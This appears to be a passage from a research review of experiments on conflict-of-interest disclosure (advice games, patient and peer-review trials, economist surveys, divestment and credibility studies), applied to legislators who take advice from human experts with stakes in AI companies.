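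These changes made disclosure less harmful, but none of the six experiments showed people choosing better with disclosure than without it. Even when choosing in private, 59 percent took the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 15 percent when the conflict was hidden. Some pressure may have remained, because their advisers would still learn what they chose days later from whether a $5 voucher arrived. Some people may also have been happy to give up a slightly better prize so that a stranger could have $5. Sah and colleagues doubt that generosity explains much of the overall pattern, because fewer people helped the adviser when a third party disclosed the conflict in secret, even though they could have helped just as much.

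### When advisers can refuse the conflict

None of the conflicted advisers in these experiments could avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared unavoidable conflicts with avoidable ones. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within 10. All participants were anonymous.

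In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had a conflict of interest. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those whose incentive stayed hidden. Advisees overestimated it by 100 with disclosure and by 14 without. As in the coin-jar study, disclosure made both the advice and the estimates worse, even though advisees reported trusting the advice less.

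In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if the advisee's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. They knew before choosing whether the advisee would learn of their choice. When it would stay hidden, 63 percent accepted the conflict of interest by choosing the $10 option, compared with 33 percent when they had to disclose it.

As a result, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who came within 10 of the right number rose from 14 to 35 percent. Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and 74 percent of those who refused gave an ethical reason. Among advisers who accepted the conflict, those who disclosed it gave advice that was no more biased than the advice of those who did not, so there was no sign of moral licensing. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people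 find it harder to feel that disclosure licenses biased advice when they chose the conflict themselves.

The third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39 percent of advisers accepted the conflict. That fell to 16 percent when disclosure was mandatory and 23 percent when it was voluntary, but the difference between those two rates was not significant. With either kind of disclosure, about half the advisees came within 10 of the right number, compared with 30 percent without it.

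Under the voluntary rule, the experimenters told advisees whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, as Grossman's and Milgrom's models would predict. Of the 20 who had accepted it, 11 disclosed it and 9 stayed silent. Outside a laboratory, usually nobody points out that an adviser has said nothing, so silence probably hurts advisers less.

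Disclosure improved advice in these experiments by reducing the number of advisers with a conflict. In the third experiment, advisers who kept their conflict overstated the number of dots by roughly 140 under all three rules. A duty to disclose may therefore do the most good by leading people to sell their shares or turn down a grant before they start advising.

How many would do so depends on what they have to give up. Refusing a few dollars is much easier than giving up years of equity in an AI company. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the interest is larger, because a larger interest looks worse when revealed. That may not hold where most experts have similar interests and people consider them normal. Cain adds that people may also rearrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure. For example, an adviser could sell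 her shares and accept an informal promise of a job, which she would not have to disclose.

### Penalties, reputation and second opinions

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested whether penalties make disclosure work better. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor could put money into an asset that paid off only if she predicted a hidden number to within 10. The adviser knew more about the number and earned more when the investor's prediction was higher. Unlike the estimators in the coin-jar study, the investor could decline to invest, which left the adviser with no bonus. In some sessions she could also pay 10 points ($1) to have the adviser fined 25 points for bad advice.

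Without disclosure, the advice was off by 20 on average, whether or not penalties were available. With disclosure alone it was off by 15, which was not a statistically significant difference, and with both disclosure and penalties it was off by 10. Investors earned an average of $9.30 with neither and $13.40 with both. Only 15 percent of the investors who knew of the conflict and could impose a penalty did, so the threat of one seems to have been enough to improve the advice.

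In this experiment, disclosure alone did not make the advice worse, although it had in the coin-jar study. Church and Kuang attribute this to advisers wanting to look unbiased so that investors would not walk away. Without penalties, 22 percent of investors who knew about the conflict refused to invest, while all who didn't know invested something. A legislator can also walk away from an adviser, but penalties would be harder to copy outside the lab, because in the lab they applied automatically and the experimenters knew the right number.

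The evidence on reputation is mixed. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, 72 participants played a game in which clients rated advisers from one to five stars and used the average ratings to choose an adviser. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar of coins. Their advice systematically favored that jar only when clients knew about the bonus, and those clients did not fully adjust for it. Deck and Tracy think that disclosure leads clients to expect self-serving advice, so slanted advice does less damage to an adviser's reputation. They ran only three sessions with disclosure and three without, so the result needs repeating.

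A 2009 study by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt was more favorable to disclosure. According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, many rounds of feedback may teach recipients how to respond to a disclosure. Sah and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that disclosure can reduce bias when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and reputation matters. In the house-price experiment, learning the true price after two of the rounds did not help participants, but two rounds may be too few to learn from.

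Professional norms may also matter. Sah argued in 2019 that disclosure can reduce bias when it reminds advisers of a duty to put their clients first. Doctors learn this duty in training, but people who advise on AI come from many fields and share no comparable code, so disclosure may not reduce their bias in this way.

A second opinion can help recipients directly. In the last study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure. When they also had advice from someone without a conflict, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if four conditions held together:

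- The recipient knew that the unbiased adviser had no conflict.
- The recipient knew that the other adviser had one.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

### How far to trust the results

The coin-jar study found that disclosure makes advisers more biased, but other experiments have not consistently found the same. The effect reappeared in the experiments with houses and dots and in Deck and Tracy's game, but not in Church and Kuang's. The dice experiments also give it little support. In the four that compared conflicted advisers who disclosed with others who did not, 79 percent of each group recommended the worse die (about 140 of the 178 who disclosed and 144 of the 182 who didn't, calculated from the percentages that Sah and colleagues report).

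Those advisers could recommend only one die or the other, so they could not exaggerate by degrees. They may also have shown moral licensing afterwards. In the first dice experiment, advisers whose partner had taken the worse die could roll either die for themselves. Of those who had disclosed, 62 percent took the better one, compared with 33 percent of those who had not. Sah and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that disclosure had eased their guilt. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and not statistically significant.

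Cain and Banker argued in 2020 that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This is a reasonable criticism of the experiment with dots, because the advisers knew the exact number, so anyone who accepted the conflict was in effect deciding to lie for money. By contrast, an AI expert who owns shares can sincerely believe that they don't affect her judgment, and she may see no reason to sell them.

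Obvious lying can't be the whole explanation, though, because advisers in the first dot experiment also knew the exact number, and disclosure made their advice much worse. Disclosure helped only when advisers could refuse the conflict. Their refusals may also depend less on guilt than on not wanting to look biased, which can worry even an adviser who is sure of her own honesty. None of these experiments tested advisers who could refuse a conflict and were also honestly unsure of the right answer, although such a test would come closest to AI advice.

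The opposite complaint is that games between strangers exaggerate the harm. Most of the advisers had no career to protect, and the recipients could not ask questions or look for other evidence. In the dice experiments, giving in to a stranger cost only a few dollars' worth of prizes. Sah and colleagues reply that larger prizes did not reduce the effect and that pressure may be stronger in a lasting relationship, but their larger prizes were only gift cards worth up to $50. Church and Kuang's results support the complaint, since disclosure did no harm once investors could walk away. The experiments are best read as showing how disclosure can fail, while trials with real patients and readers are a better guide to how often it does.

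In these games, nearly all the advice from advisers with a conflict was bad, so the games provide little evidence of how much harm disclosure does when it leads people to discount good advice from such an adviser.

### A legislator with staff and rival witnesses

Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with conflicted advisers often enough to know how much to discount, such as institutional investors, experienced attorneys and managers in government agencies. Legislators only partly fit this description, because they hear from interested parties every week but rarely find out whether a particular piece of technical advice was right. They may also know less about the conflict than the people in the experiments did. Estimators in the coin-jar study knew that their adviser wanted a high guess, but a declaration of AI shares does not make clear which way the adviser is biased.

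Staff can remove some of the social pressure to follow the advice. A clerk could collect the declarations and circulate them before a hearing, so that members learn of a conflict from someone other than the witness. Members could also wait until the witness has left before they discuss the advice. Pressure is likely to be greatest in a private briefing, where an adviser discloses her shares in person and then asks for a particular clause. Legislators may also find it easier to give in out of politeness than people in the dice experiments did, because the public bears most of the harm from a legislator's decision, while the participants' decisions affected their own prizes.

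Rival witnesses on the same panel meet the condition that both opinions arrive together, but separate briefings do not. The other conditions are harder to meet, because few AI experts have no stake and slanted advice is hard to recognize on a disputed question. The experiment also paired a conflicted adviser with an unconflicted one and did not test two advisers with opposite interests, which a legislator is more likely to get.

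The timing of disclosure is easier to control. Advisers in the second and third dot experiments knew about the disclosure rule before they decided whether to accept the conflict. A committee could likewise tell experts at first contact what they will have to declare, while they can still sell shares or turn down a contract. An expert with unvested equity who won't forfeit it or decline the role is in the same position as the advisers in the first dot experiment, whose advice got worse.

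## Trials of disclosure with patients, doctors, reviewers and economists

In laboratory games, disclosure did harm when it led advisers to exaggerate or made recipients feel obliged to follow the advice. Researchers have also tested disclosure with hospital patients, practicing doctors, journal reviewers and economists. Few of these trials can show whether the advice was good, and therefore whether people were right to lower their trust or leave it unchanged.

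### Patients

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, studied 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital. Each had an appointment with a doctor who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients got an ordinary reminder letter. Others got one that disclosed the doctor's financial ties, and some of those letters also explained the risks or benefits of such ties.

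Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely than other patients to miss or cancel their appointments. After the visit, 867 of 1,276 patients completed a survey. Those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's finances than the others did, but trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much. Explaining the risks or benefits made no difference.

The patients may have decided that the payments were harmless, or they may not have known what to do with the information. Changing doctors is also a lot of trouble. Rose and colleagues conclude that such letters inform patients but don't reliably lead them to allow for a doctor's bias. The letters didn't backfire either. They arrived before the visit, so patients didn't have to react in front of the doctor.

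Sunita Sah led a study of prostate cancer patients in which disclosure in person had a different effect. The study concerned specialty bias, which is doctors' tendency to recommend the treatment they provide. The University of Utah's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) cites a survey in which 79 percent of male surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had early prostate cancer, and 92 percent of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation.

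The researchers first analyzed conversations between 219 patients and their surgeons at four veterans' hospitals. In 35 of these conversations, the surgeon admitted a bias toward operating. Afterward, 71 percent of those patients leaned toward surgery, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand. But surgeons who admitted the bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, so the admission may explain only part of the gap.

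In a follow-up experiment, 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor play a surgeon who described surgery and radiation. When he admitted a bias, 74 percent of the men chose surgery, compared with 64 percent when he did not. Of the men who heard the admission, 66 percent thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40 percent of the others. The men who heard it nevertheless trusted him more and thought him more competent.

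Disclosure raised trust here, unlike in the dice experiments, perhaps because patients took a surgeon's preference for surgery as a sign of expertise. An AI researcher who tells a legislator, "I've worked on catastrophic risk for ten years, so I lean toward strict rules," might also gain trust.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

Peer reviewers are better placed than patients to use a disclosure, because they know the field and their job is to look for faults. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally shows authors' disclosures to editors but not to reviewers. Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts, and the researchers sent the disclosures to about half the reviewers. For 888 manuscripts, at least one reviewer had received the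 disclosure and at least one had not, so the researchers could compare their reviews of the same manuscript.

Reviewers rated how desirable each paper was for publication on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.74 among reviewers who received the declarations and 2.70 among those who did not. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the average was higher with disclosure, at 2.96 compared with 2.85. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference ran from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.26. Editors at the journal had earlier said that it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

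Inattention doesn't explain much of this, because 78 percent of the reviewers who received a declaration and answered a later survey remembered seeing it. A better objection is that many of the conflicts were mild. Of the 525 papers with a declared conflict, only 115 listed commercial funding, while others listed government or nonprofit grants. When reviewers of conflicted papers were asked whether the authors had significant conflicts, their average answer was 2.11 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). But disclosure made no difference to the commercially funded papers either (2.88 against 2.85), though the estimate is less precise with so few papers.

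Reviewers also did not see the authors' names, so they could not be more lenient with a famous colleague, whereas a legislator usually knows who is giving the advice.

### Doctors reading about drug trials

In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors discounted research funded by drug companies. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes the experiment, in which 269 physicians read summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigor (low, medium or high) and in stated funding source (none, the US National Institutes of Health or a drug company). The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but at any given level of rigor, they were less willing to believe and act on a company-funded trial.

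Three later trials, all with doctors who did not know what the researchers were testing, found no such effect on confidence. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial with 354 general practitioners in France. Each read a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials whose results favored the drug. The summary mentioned no interests, the funder alone, or the funder and the authors' own conflicts. Average confidence in the conclusions differed among the three groups by less than a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and its results are compatible with full disclosure lowering confidence by up to 1.3 points.

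Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) got a more precise result in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*. They had 395 Dutch psychiatrists each read a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic, vinquerine. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a drug company had funded it and 4.76 when it mentioned no funding. But they were suspicious of favourable results, rating a trial in which vinquerine beat the standard drug as less credible (4.29) than one in which it did not (5.10).

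The British trial is closest to policy advice because it used articles that tell doctors how to treat a condition. In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues gave 749 doctors a review of either gout or dyspepsia with one of four statements about the author's interests. The statements did not significantly affect the doctors' confidence in the article. They also did not significantly affect willingness to change practice among doctors whose own practice differed from the article's advice. Fewer than 10 percent of invited doctors volunteered, and the result on changing practice rests on only 139 answers.

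| Trial | Readers | What each reader judged | Knew the aim | Effect of disclosure on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US physicians | Three summaries of invented trials | Yes | Lower for industry funding |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | One summary of a real trial | No | No significant change |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | One summary of an invented trial | No | No significant change |
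| Schroter and colleagues | 749 British doctors | One shortened real review | No | No significant change |

### What economists and the public say

The most detailed figures on discounting come from a survey about economic research by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). In the autumn of 2023, they questioned leading academic economists (18 percent of the 3,051 they reached replied), other academic economists (8 percent of 12,336) and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults.

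Respondents read nine short descriptions of findings, seven from economics and two from science, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a conflict of interest and chose one of seven answers about how it changed their trust. The researchers randomly varied details such as the size of a payment, and told respondents that every article had appeared in a highly reputable journal.

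On average, trust fell by 28 percent. The researchers calculated this figure by counting an answer that the conflict "somewhat" reduced trust as a 20 percent fall, "seriously" as 50 percent and "completely" as 100 percent. Other values would give a different average, so comparisons between types of conflict are more reliable than the average itself. On the economics questions, trust fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among ordinary economists and 25 percent among the leading ones.

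| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested firm | −37% |
| Author received a $1 million consulting fee from an interested firm | −44% |
| Author earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company | −36% |
| Author earned $400,000 as an expert witness for the US Justice Department | −21% |
| Author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
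| Company supplied private data, and the finding favored its industry | −27% |
| Company supplied private data, and the finding went against its industry | −13% |
| Company that supplied the data could review the results before publication | −52% |
| Company that supplied the data had waived that right | +12% |

A fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only another seven percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a belief among respondents that conflicts work through motivated reasoning, because people who thought researchers changed their conclusions for money should have cared more about the amount. A simpler explanation is that each respondent saw only one amount and had nothing to compare it with. Either way, an adviser who sells most of her AI shares and discloses the rest may regain little trust, even though her incentive has shrunk.

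The right to review results reduced trust more than anything else in the survey, including a million-dollar fee, probably because it lets a company influence what gets published. Economists reacted more strongly than the public. Their trust also rose by about 20 percent when the company had waived the right, while the public's hardly changed. Economists who had used private data themselves were among those who valued a waiver most. Journals usually ask who supplied the data, but their standard disclosures seldom give the exact terms. Disclosures can also omit the terms when an AI developer gives an outside evaluator access to a model.

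Some respondents also considered whether a finding suited its author. In one example, a study on taxes and growth was by someone who had written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth. Economists' trust fell by 5 percent when the study agreed with the book and rose by 4 percent when it disagreed, which is consistent with Calvert's argument about biased advisers. The public's trust fell by 19 percent in both cases.

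Economists were more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When a study was about a trading strategy and its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 percent among financial economists and 36 percent among specialists in industrial organization, who study competition and mergers. When the study was about a supermarket merger and its author had been a well-paid witness for a company, trust fell by 39 percent among financial economists and 23 percent among the merger specialists. Economists also judged themselves more leniently than their profession: 78 percent said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2 percent said so without qualification about economists in general. A panel of AI experts might therefore be too lenient about the interests that are most common in its field.

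### From lost trust to a discount

Barrios and colleagues argue that the 28 percent fall understates how much a conflict reduces a paper's value to readers. Readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted, so they trust a paper less than they would if they knew it had no conflict. The "conflict-of-interest discount" compares a paper known to be conflicted with one known not to be.

Suppose a reader's trust in a paper is 100 before any disclosure and 72 after learning of a conflict. To estimate how many conflicts readers expect, the researchers examined articles published in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023 and found a potential conflict in 39 percent. If readers expect that share, their initial trust of 100 is an average in which conflicted papers count for 39 percent and clean papers for 61 percent. Trust in a clean paper must then be about 118, because 0.39 × 72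 + 0.61 × 118 is 100. Trust in a conflicted paper, at 72, is 39 percent lower than trust in a clean one.

If r is the fall in trust and λ the expected share of conflicted papers, the general formula is:

discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

With r = 0.28 and λ = 0.39, the discount is 39 percent, which equals the share of conflicted papers only by coincidence. For a right to review results, the discount is 58 percent.

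The formula assumes that readers know how common conflicts are, which the survey did not test. The researchers found potential conflicts in only 29 percent of articles in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, and using that share would lower the average discount to 35 percent. If readers expected no conflicts, the discount would be 28 percent, the same as the fall in trust.

### Whether the discount is deserved

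Whether a fall in trust is warranted depends on how biased conflicted research is. Barrios and colleagues work this out with a standard model of how often published findings are true. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, half of them true. Their studies detect 80 percent of the true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5 percent of the false hypotheses. That makes 40 correct positive findings and 2.5 wrong ones, so 94 percent of positive findings are true. If bias turns half of the negative results into positive ones, there are 45 correct positive findings and about 26 wrong ones, so only 63 percent are true.

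They chose that amount of bias to match research on whether central banks can stimulate the economy by buying bonds. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors had reported a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. About 60 percent of the papers had such an author, so a rational reader who learned that a paper had one should have lowered their trust in it by 16 percent. In the most similar survey question, about a former witness for the Justice Department, trust fell by 8 percent when no fee was mentioned and 21 percent when one was. These drops are reasonably close to 16 percent, but this is a single comparison between two rather different conflicts.

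The same model suggests a much smaller discount for drug trials. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 articles on industry sponsorship in medicine. If half of independent randomized trials favor a drug, their figures imply that about 56 percent of sponsored ones do. With that six-point difference, the model gives a discount of about 6 percent. For observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment and have more freedom in their analysis, the figures are 50 and 96 percent, and the discount is about 31 percent.

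By this standard, the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment seem to have overreacted. Barrios and colleagues say the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. Kesselheim and his colleagues worried that doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials. Darrow says they thought a trial's rigor should matter more than its funder.

In the doctors' defense, sponsors can also withhold data, exaggerate effect sizes or hire ghostwriters. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers can't see most of this, so it may be rational to trust company trials somewhat less, though nobody knows exactly how much less.

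Advice about AI policy usually resembles an observational study more than a randomized trial, because the adviser chooses which evidence to use and how to weigh it. But the result of a published test that others can repeat should be discounted less than the same adviser's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A legislator who discounts everything a conflicted expert says by the same amount will trust some claims too little and others too much.

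### Why people say they discount and often don't

The trials that found discounting drew attention to the conflict. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post from NEJM, which published Kesselheim's experiment, notes that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Each doctor also read three summaries, each with a different kind of funding, which made the comparison easy to notice. Barrios and colleagues told respondents what the survey was about and asked directly how each disclosure changed their trust. Doctors and economists know they are supposed to be wary of industry money, and a question like this encourages them to say they are.

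John and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier experiments. They pointed out that reviewers normally see one paper at a time, without an unconflicted version to compare it with. They mentioned a previous study in which each participant read only one summary, and disclosure also had no effect on credibility in that study.

People can also believe that conflicts matter in general without applying that belief to the case in front of them. The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. Those who felt most strongly about this were no more skeptical of the company-funded trial than the others. John and colleagues' reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked those who had seen the declaration how they would have scored the paper without it,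 and the rest how they would have scored it with the declaration, the answers hardly differed from their actual scores (2.67 against 2.69).

The reviewers may not have known what correction to make. A declaration doesn't tell them whether to reject the paper, check the methods more carefully or take a point off its score. UCSF's announcement of the trial, *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), gives the lack of clear guidelines as the likely reason for the result. John and colleagues suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or an expert in research methods. A legislative committee could similarly have its own staff check the main factual claims of any witness who declares a large interest, so that members don't have to guess how much to discount the testimony.

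Readers with a full manuscript may also feel that they can judge its quality without knowing who paid for it. That is reasonable if any bias shows in the text, but they can't see an analysis that the authors ran and left out.

Some evidence suggests that readers discount conflicted research in real decisions, though less than in surveys. Barrios and colleagues describe a 2023 study, by Christian Leuz and others, of a University of Chicago program that recommends important new research to family doctors. Disclosed industry ties made an article 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to be recommended. Barrios and colleagues think the true loss of trust is larger, because the people who choose the articles may not want to offend powerful authors. But in their own data on two economics journals, other researchers cited conflicted papers about as often as unconflicted ones.

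### Legislative staff

Experiments with legislative staff have mostly tested whom they will listen to. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) gave 436 congressional staffers an imaginary request and varied who made it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. They were more likely to use information and to recommend acting on it when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology.

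Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested how real congressional offices treat donors. They studied a political group that asked 191 offices for meetings with local campaign donors, but told only some of the offices that the visitors had given money. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, 19 percent of the visitors described as donors met senior staff, compared with 5 percent of those described as constituents. The two experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that staffers' survey answers may be a poor guide to what they do. Since mentioning donations got visitors more attention, a witness who declares a large stake in an AI company might also seem more important, as well as less impartial.

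In an earlier experiment, *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, LaPira (2013) simulated lobbying on health policy and found that staffers gave priority to issues that credible coalitions supported. Evidence-based arguments helped only with staffers who made decisions in a particular way. If a familiar or like-minded source already seems credible to staffers, disclosing its funding may not change much.

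None of these three experiments was about AI or tested whether legislators or their staff give less weight to an adviser who discloses a financial interest. The closest evidence comes from doctors, reviewers and economists. A committee could test this by giving all its staff a witness's written testimony, giving only half of them the witness's declaration of interests, and comparing the briefing notes the two groups write.

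## Experiments on advisers who give up money

Disclosure leaves the adviser's interest in place. Giving up money might do more, both by removing her motive for slanting her advice and by convincing listeners that she means what she says. Most of the relevant experiments test only whether it convinces listeners.

### Good advice from an adviser with a conflict

In the laboratory games on disclosure, most of the advice from conflicted advisers was bad. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied advisers who have a conflict but give good advice anyway. They ran six experiments with 1,766 people. In the first five, participants chose between two lotteries, called portfolios. Portfolio A paid $17 on average and portfolio B paid $13, and 93 percent of people in a pilot survey preferred A. Each participant then read a recommendation from a "financial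 advisor" and said whether they would want a different advisor next time.

In the first three experiments, the adviser recommended A and earned $10 if the client chose it, so her interest matched the client's. Clients still trusted her less when she disclosed the bonus, even when they could see every prize and judge the advice for themselves. In the first experiment, 13 percent of these fully informed clients chose the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4 percent without one. Presenting the disclosure as voluntary did not help. Sah and Feiler call this loss of trust the "disclosure penalty". They think people ask themselves what sort of adviser gets into such a position.

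The later experiments attached the bonus to portfolio B, so an adviser who recommended A gave up money. Clients could know this only if she disclosed the bonus. Sah and Feiler call advice an "altruistic signal" when it visibly costs the adviser money and people therefore take it as a sign of good faith. The table shows the percentage of clients who wanted a different adviser.

| Experiment and advice | Bonus hidden | Bonus disclosed | Disclosed as outside the adviser's control |
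|---|---|---|---|
| 1: better portfolio, which earns her the bonus | 14 | 33 | |
| 3: same, with voluntary disclosure | 27 | 50 | |
| 4: worse portfolio, which earns her the bonus | 32 | 56 | |
| 4: better portfolio, which costs her the bonus | 19 | 20 | |
| 5: better portfolio, which costs her the bonus | 14 | 18 | 7 |

Disclosure made no real difference to advisers who gave up the bonus. Sah and Feiler suggest that the altruistic signal and the disclosure penalty canceled each other out, though the result would look the same if clients had ignored both. The fifth experiment supports their explanation. Clients who learned that the experimenters had assigned the bonus, and that the adviser had no say in it, rated her as more trustworthy than clients who knew nothing about the bonus (5.47 against 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7). The difference in how many wanted to switch (7 percent against 14)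 was not statistically significant.

In the sixth experiment, 212 people imagined that their daughter had been in a minor car accident and that a doctor advised against a CT scan. For half of them, the doctor added that the hospital, like most others, charged for each service, so he would earn money from a scan. Those participants trusted him more than the other half did (5.69 against 5.29) and were more willing to listen to him in future.

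In these experiments, trust rose only when the advice cost the adviser money and the conflict was not her own doing. An employee of an AI company who receives equity as part of a standard pay package could perhaps say her conflict was not her own doing, but someone who founded a company or bought shares could not.

The altruistic signal also requires the adviser to keep the conflict. Once she sells her AI shares, she no longer gives up money each time she recommends a rule that would lower their value, so listeners can judge her altruism only by the sale.

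### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists had noticed decades earlier that unexpected advice can be persuasive. A textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly describes a 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal argued persuasively for stronger law enforcement. According to the chapter, people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

In 1978, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished reporting bias, where listeners may suspect that a speaker knows the truth but is unwilling to say it, from knowledge bias, where they may suspect that his background has given him a one-sided view. They found that speakers were more persuasive when they took a position that people would not expect from their background or audience.

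Selling shares does much more to address the suspicion that an adviser is misleading people for money than the suspicion that her employer has shaped her views. After selling, someone who has spent ten years at an AI company may have no financial reason to mislead anyone, but she still learned most of what she knows from the company and her colleagues.

### Climate researchers and their carbon footprints

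The closest parallel to AI safety advocacy is research on climate scientists who urge other people to cut emissions. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) tested whether audiences care how such scientists live. Two large online surveys found that Americans were more likely to follow energy-saving advice from researchers with small carbon footprints, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016).

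Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop* reports that buying carbon offsets reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that participants reacted more to a researcher's energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's emissions. An AI adviser's audience might likewise be more impressed by a token salary, which is easy to understand, than by the adviser giving up unvested equity worth much more.

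*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested whether the effect extends to support for laws. Its 3,646 participants read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked about his own energy use, he described either a modest, efficient home or a large one with high bills.

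On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the efficient home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy changed much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant.

Attari and colleagues also found that people who thought the researcher credible were far more likely to support his policy. After he proposed a carbon tax, 69 of the 81 participants who gave him the highest credibility ratings supported it, compared with 4 of the 34 who gave him the lowest. But participants stated their view of the policy before they rated the researcher, so some may have rated him lower because they disliked the tax. The 0.2-point difference better estimates the effect of changing his behavior, because the experimenters assigned his energy use at random.

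Their second study is the most relevant to divestment because it tested whether a researcher could regain lost credibility. The 1,772 participants read about a researcher who flew a lot or used a lot of energy at home. In some versions, he had since changed his habits partly or completely. Complete reform at home meant moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels, while partial reform meant using efficient light bulbs and changing the thermostat setting. Either brought his credibility close to that of the low-footprint researchers in the 2016 study.

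If people judged shareholdings the same way, an adviser could sell a small part of her stake and regain most of the lost trust while keeping most of her incentive. The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests otherwise, because a small fee reduced trust almost as much as a very large one. The results may differ because people saw the light bulbs as a sign of effort and the consulting fee as a sign of a tie to a company.

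A large carbon footprint is also not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, because a researcher with high energy bills would lose money from the carbon tax he recommends. Going by the 1966 study, arguing against his own interest should have made his audience trust him more, but they trusted him less, apparently because his behavior contradicted his message.

Some listeners may admire an adviser who warns about AI while holding AI shares, because the rules she recommends would cost her money. Others may conclude that she doesn't believe her own warnings, or she would have sold the shares. Selling them answers that doubt, but she then loses the credit she got for recommending rules against her own financial interest.

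All these participants were reacting to imaginary researchers. A 2018 study by Kraft-Todd and others, which Attari and colleagues cite, provides some evidence from real advocacy. It found that people who promoted solar panels were far more effective if they had installed panels themselves. Attari and colleagues didn't test how long the effects last or whether they reach legislators. They note that legislators respond much more to organized activists than to public opinion, so a modest change in public support may not affect a vote.

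### When good deeds look self-serving

People can also think worse of someone for doing good. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, described a man who volunteers for many hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wants to date her. Participants rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 when she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 when she worked at a coffee shop, though his motive was the same. Participants who read both versions rated him about the same in each, which suggests that many would not defend the difference if they noticed it.

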